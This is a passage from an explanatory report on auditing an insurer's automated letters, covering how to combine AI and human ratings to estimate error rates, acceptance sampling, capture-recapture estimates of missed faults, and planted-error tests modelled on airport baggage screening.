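Suppose the AI flags 4.5% of all letters as faulty. In a random sample of 1,000 that people also check, the AI flags 5.0% and people find 2.2% faulty. The AI overstates the rate by 2.8 points, so the estimate for all letters is 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7%. The 2.2% was a little high because the sample happened to contain a larger share of letters that the AI flags.

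Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that this kind of estimate stays unbiased however bad the AI is, because the investigator controls who gets a human check. A good AI reduces the number of human ratings needed. If n* is the number that would be enough without AI, N is the number of AI ratings, and R² is the squared correlation between the AI-based prediction and the human rating, the human ratings needed are

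n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

If AI ratings predict human ratings with an R² of 0.7, 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 AI ratings give as precise an estimate as 200 human ratings alone. More AI ratings would only slightly reduce the number of human ratings needed, since it can't fall below 200 × 0.3 = 60.

For rare faults, R² is likely to be much lower. The AI checker pplx, from the comparison of decision models, would flag 137 of the insurer's 200 faulty letters and 314 sound ones, which gives an R² of 0.19. People would then have to check 822 letters instead of 1,000. With gpt-6-sol, which catches more faults but raises far more false alarms, they would have to check 965.

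Simply subtracting the AI's average error, as in the example, can make the estimate worse than using the human ratings alone. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) states that this subtraction helps only if the differences between human and AI ratings vary less than the human ratings themselves. For rare faults, this means roughly that more than half of the AI's flags must be right, but only 30% of pplx's would be. The insurer can avoid the problem by first converting each AI verdict into the error rate that people usually find among letters with that verdict.

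Kim's method assumes that human ratings are correct. If auditors miss 30% of faults, the combined estimate will be 30% too low, and the insurer still has to correct it. The insurer also has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and will check too few letters if the pilot overstates it.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories often use acceptance sampling, which means checking a sample to decide whether to ship a batch, without trying to estimate an error rate precisely. The insurer, which sends about 500 letters a working day, could hold each day's letters, check 50 at random, and release the batch only if all 50 are sound. If auditors catch every fault in the sample, the chances are as follows.

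| Faulty letters among the 500 | Chance that the insurer releases the batch |
|---|---|
| 1 (0.2%) | 90% |
| 10 (2%) | 35% |
| 50 (10%) | Under 1% |

The plan is good at stopping large failures, such as a template change that ruins a tenth of the day's letters. It is useless for sorting batches that have the same error rate. If every batch contains ten faulty letters, the insurer releases about a third of the batches and holds the rest, but the released batches are no better than the held ones.

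The same checks can serve both purposes. Fifty letters a day add up to 1,000 a month, enough for a reasonable estimate of the error rate. The estimate has to include the samples from batches that the insurer held back. Otherwise it will always be zero, because the insurer releases only batches whose samples contain no errors.

### Faults that two reviewers both missed

Measuring the reviewers requires estimating how many faults they missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch carry marks.

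Suppose two reviewers read the same letters independently. One finds 40 errors and the other 30, with 24 in common. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. If 40 errors are 80% of the total, there are 50:

Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Between them they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four errors escaped both.

The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other, but usually some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer finds about 50, with 41 in common, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41 = 61. Together they found 59 different errors, so the insurer would conclude that two escaped, when 41 actually did.

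Errors that neither reviewer can detect don't affect the estimate at all. If no reviewer can open the call records, two of them could agree perfectly and miss every invented phone call. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum, at least when both reviewers do the same kind of check. (If one specialises in deadlines and the other in deductibles, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.)

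Double reading is also expensive as a test. At an error rate of 2%, two people would each have to read 2,500 letters to encounter 50 faults, at a total cost of $25,000.

### Planted errors as a routine test

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener suspects a threat, they press a button and the system shows whether it was a test. A message also appears when the screener misses a planted image, according to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005).

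In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to put a fictional threat in 2.9% of bags. They examined how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, using reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill, as the measure.

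| Reliability | Suggested use | Tests needed per screener in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions that affect the individual | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | Ideal for such decisions | 357 to 728 |

The numbers rose over the four years, probably because scores did. Once most screeners find over 90% of the planted threats, the test can no longer distinguish between them. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the pictures.

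The scores predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. The test is therefore better at ranking screeners and tracking changes than at measuring how many real threats they miss.

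If letter reviewers differ from one another about as much as these screeners did, the insurer would need about 214 planted letters per reviewer every six months for a reliability of 0.8. For five reviewers, reading those 1,070 letters would cost about $5,350. With 500 planted letters in total, the insurer could estimate the team's overall detection rate with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The reviewers should also get some letters that specialists have confirmed to be sound, because planted errors alone can't reveal false alarms. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate, because the airport's system gave only the total number of bags that screeners had rejected when no threat was projected, and many of those bags broke a rule, such as the limit on liquids.

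Realistic planted errors are hard to invent. The best ones probably come from audits of released letters, since those errors have already gone undetected once. Errors the reviewers logged themselves would make the test too easy. The insurer also has to keep the planted errors secret. According to *Aviation Security*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, American airports ran covert tests with local role players, some of whom screeners might have recognised. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse.

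### Plants that escape

If the insurer's reviewers caught 70% of the 1,070 planted letters, they would pass about 320, and those would go to members unless a safeguard stopped them.

Airport police have made this mistake with real explosives. In January 2010, Slovak border police hid explosives in a passenger's luggage to test a sniffer dog. The dog found them, but The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors* reports that the dog's handler removed one batch, was called to another job and forgot the second. The passenger, an electrician, unknowingly took it to his flat in Dublin. RTÉ's *Slovakian police apologise over explosives* reports that the Slovak airport's warning reached a baggage company instead of the Irish police. Schneier's *How Not to Test Airport Security* discusses a similar exercise at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, where police lost track of a passenger's bag.

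Threat image projection avoids this danger because the threat exists only on the screen. The insurer can do the same by altering a copy of a letter and having software stop the copy from being mailed, whatever the reviewer decides. The reviewer must also read the original. At the airport in Buser's study, screeners who spotted a projected threat had to examine the bag again without it, because the bag could contain a real threat.

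Automatic release needs a similar rule. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), software that clears simple X-ray images must not clear any that contain a projected threat. If the insurer's software released a planted letter because of its high confidence score, the reviewer would never see it and the test would not measure the reviewer's performance.

### When a result should change something

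The insurer should decide in advance what result will trigger action, because otherwise managers can explain away each bad month as chance. Suppose it checks 600 randomly chosen released letters a month and expects three (0.5%) to be faulty. It could investigate whenever auditors find eight or more.

| True error rate | Chance of eight or more faults in a month |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 26% |
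| 1.5% | 68% |
| 2% | 91% |

This rule would cause a false alarm about once in seven years, but it would take nearly four months on average to detect that the error rate had doubled. A lower trigger or a larger sample would shorten the delay. Pinterest, which uses much larger samples, compares seven-day averages and alerts an employee when a change is unlikely to be due to chance. In the three policy areas for which it has published figures, it can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. Dobi and colleagues found that day-to-day movements often come from labelling decisions or a shift in topics, so the insurer should first confirm that the audit itself hasn't changed.

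The right response depends on where the faults are. In the stratified audit above, three of the 292 low-risk letters where a fault would cost $2,000 were faulty. That rate of 1.0% is well above the 0.36% at which a check pays for itself, so the insurer should review all 500 such letters each month. This costs $2,500 a month and would prevent about $7,200 in expected losses. The two faults among 176 medium-risk letters need no response, because 1.1% is close to the expected rate and far below the 7.1% threshold that applies when a fault would cost $100.

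The same three faults also suggest that the score is wrong, since the predicted risk for these letters was 0.2%. The insurer should recalibrate it using the audited letters, weighted to account for their chances of selection. If the audit finds that low-scored and high-scored letters are now equally likely to be faulty, recalibrating won't help and the insurer needs a different score.

Poor results on planted errors should lead to changes in the reviewers' work. The US Transportation Security Administration requires its airport managers to check projection results monthly and to retrain screeners who score below a target. But GAO found that almost 14% of airports had reported no results in the 2013 fiscal year, partly because the test was switched off on new X-ray machines. If all the insurer's reviewers do badly at once, retraining individuals probably won't be enough, and the insurer should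 first look at their workload and whether they can open the records they need.

Some faults justify stopping release after a single case. If an auditor finds that the software counted an appeal deadline from the wrong date, every letter that uses the same rule is probably wrong, and waiting for seven more cases would harm more members. The insurer should hold all such letters, check the ones already sent, and write to the affected members while they can still appeal.
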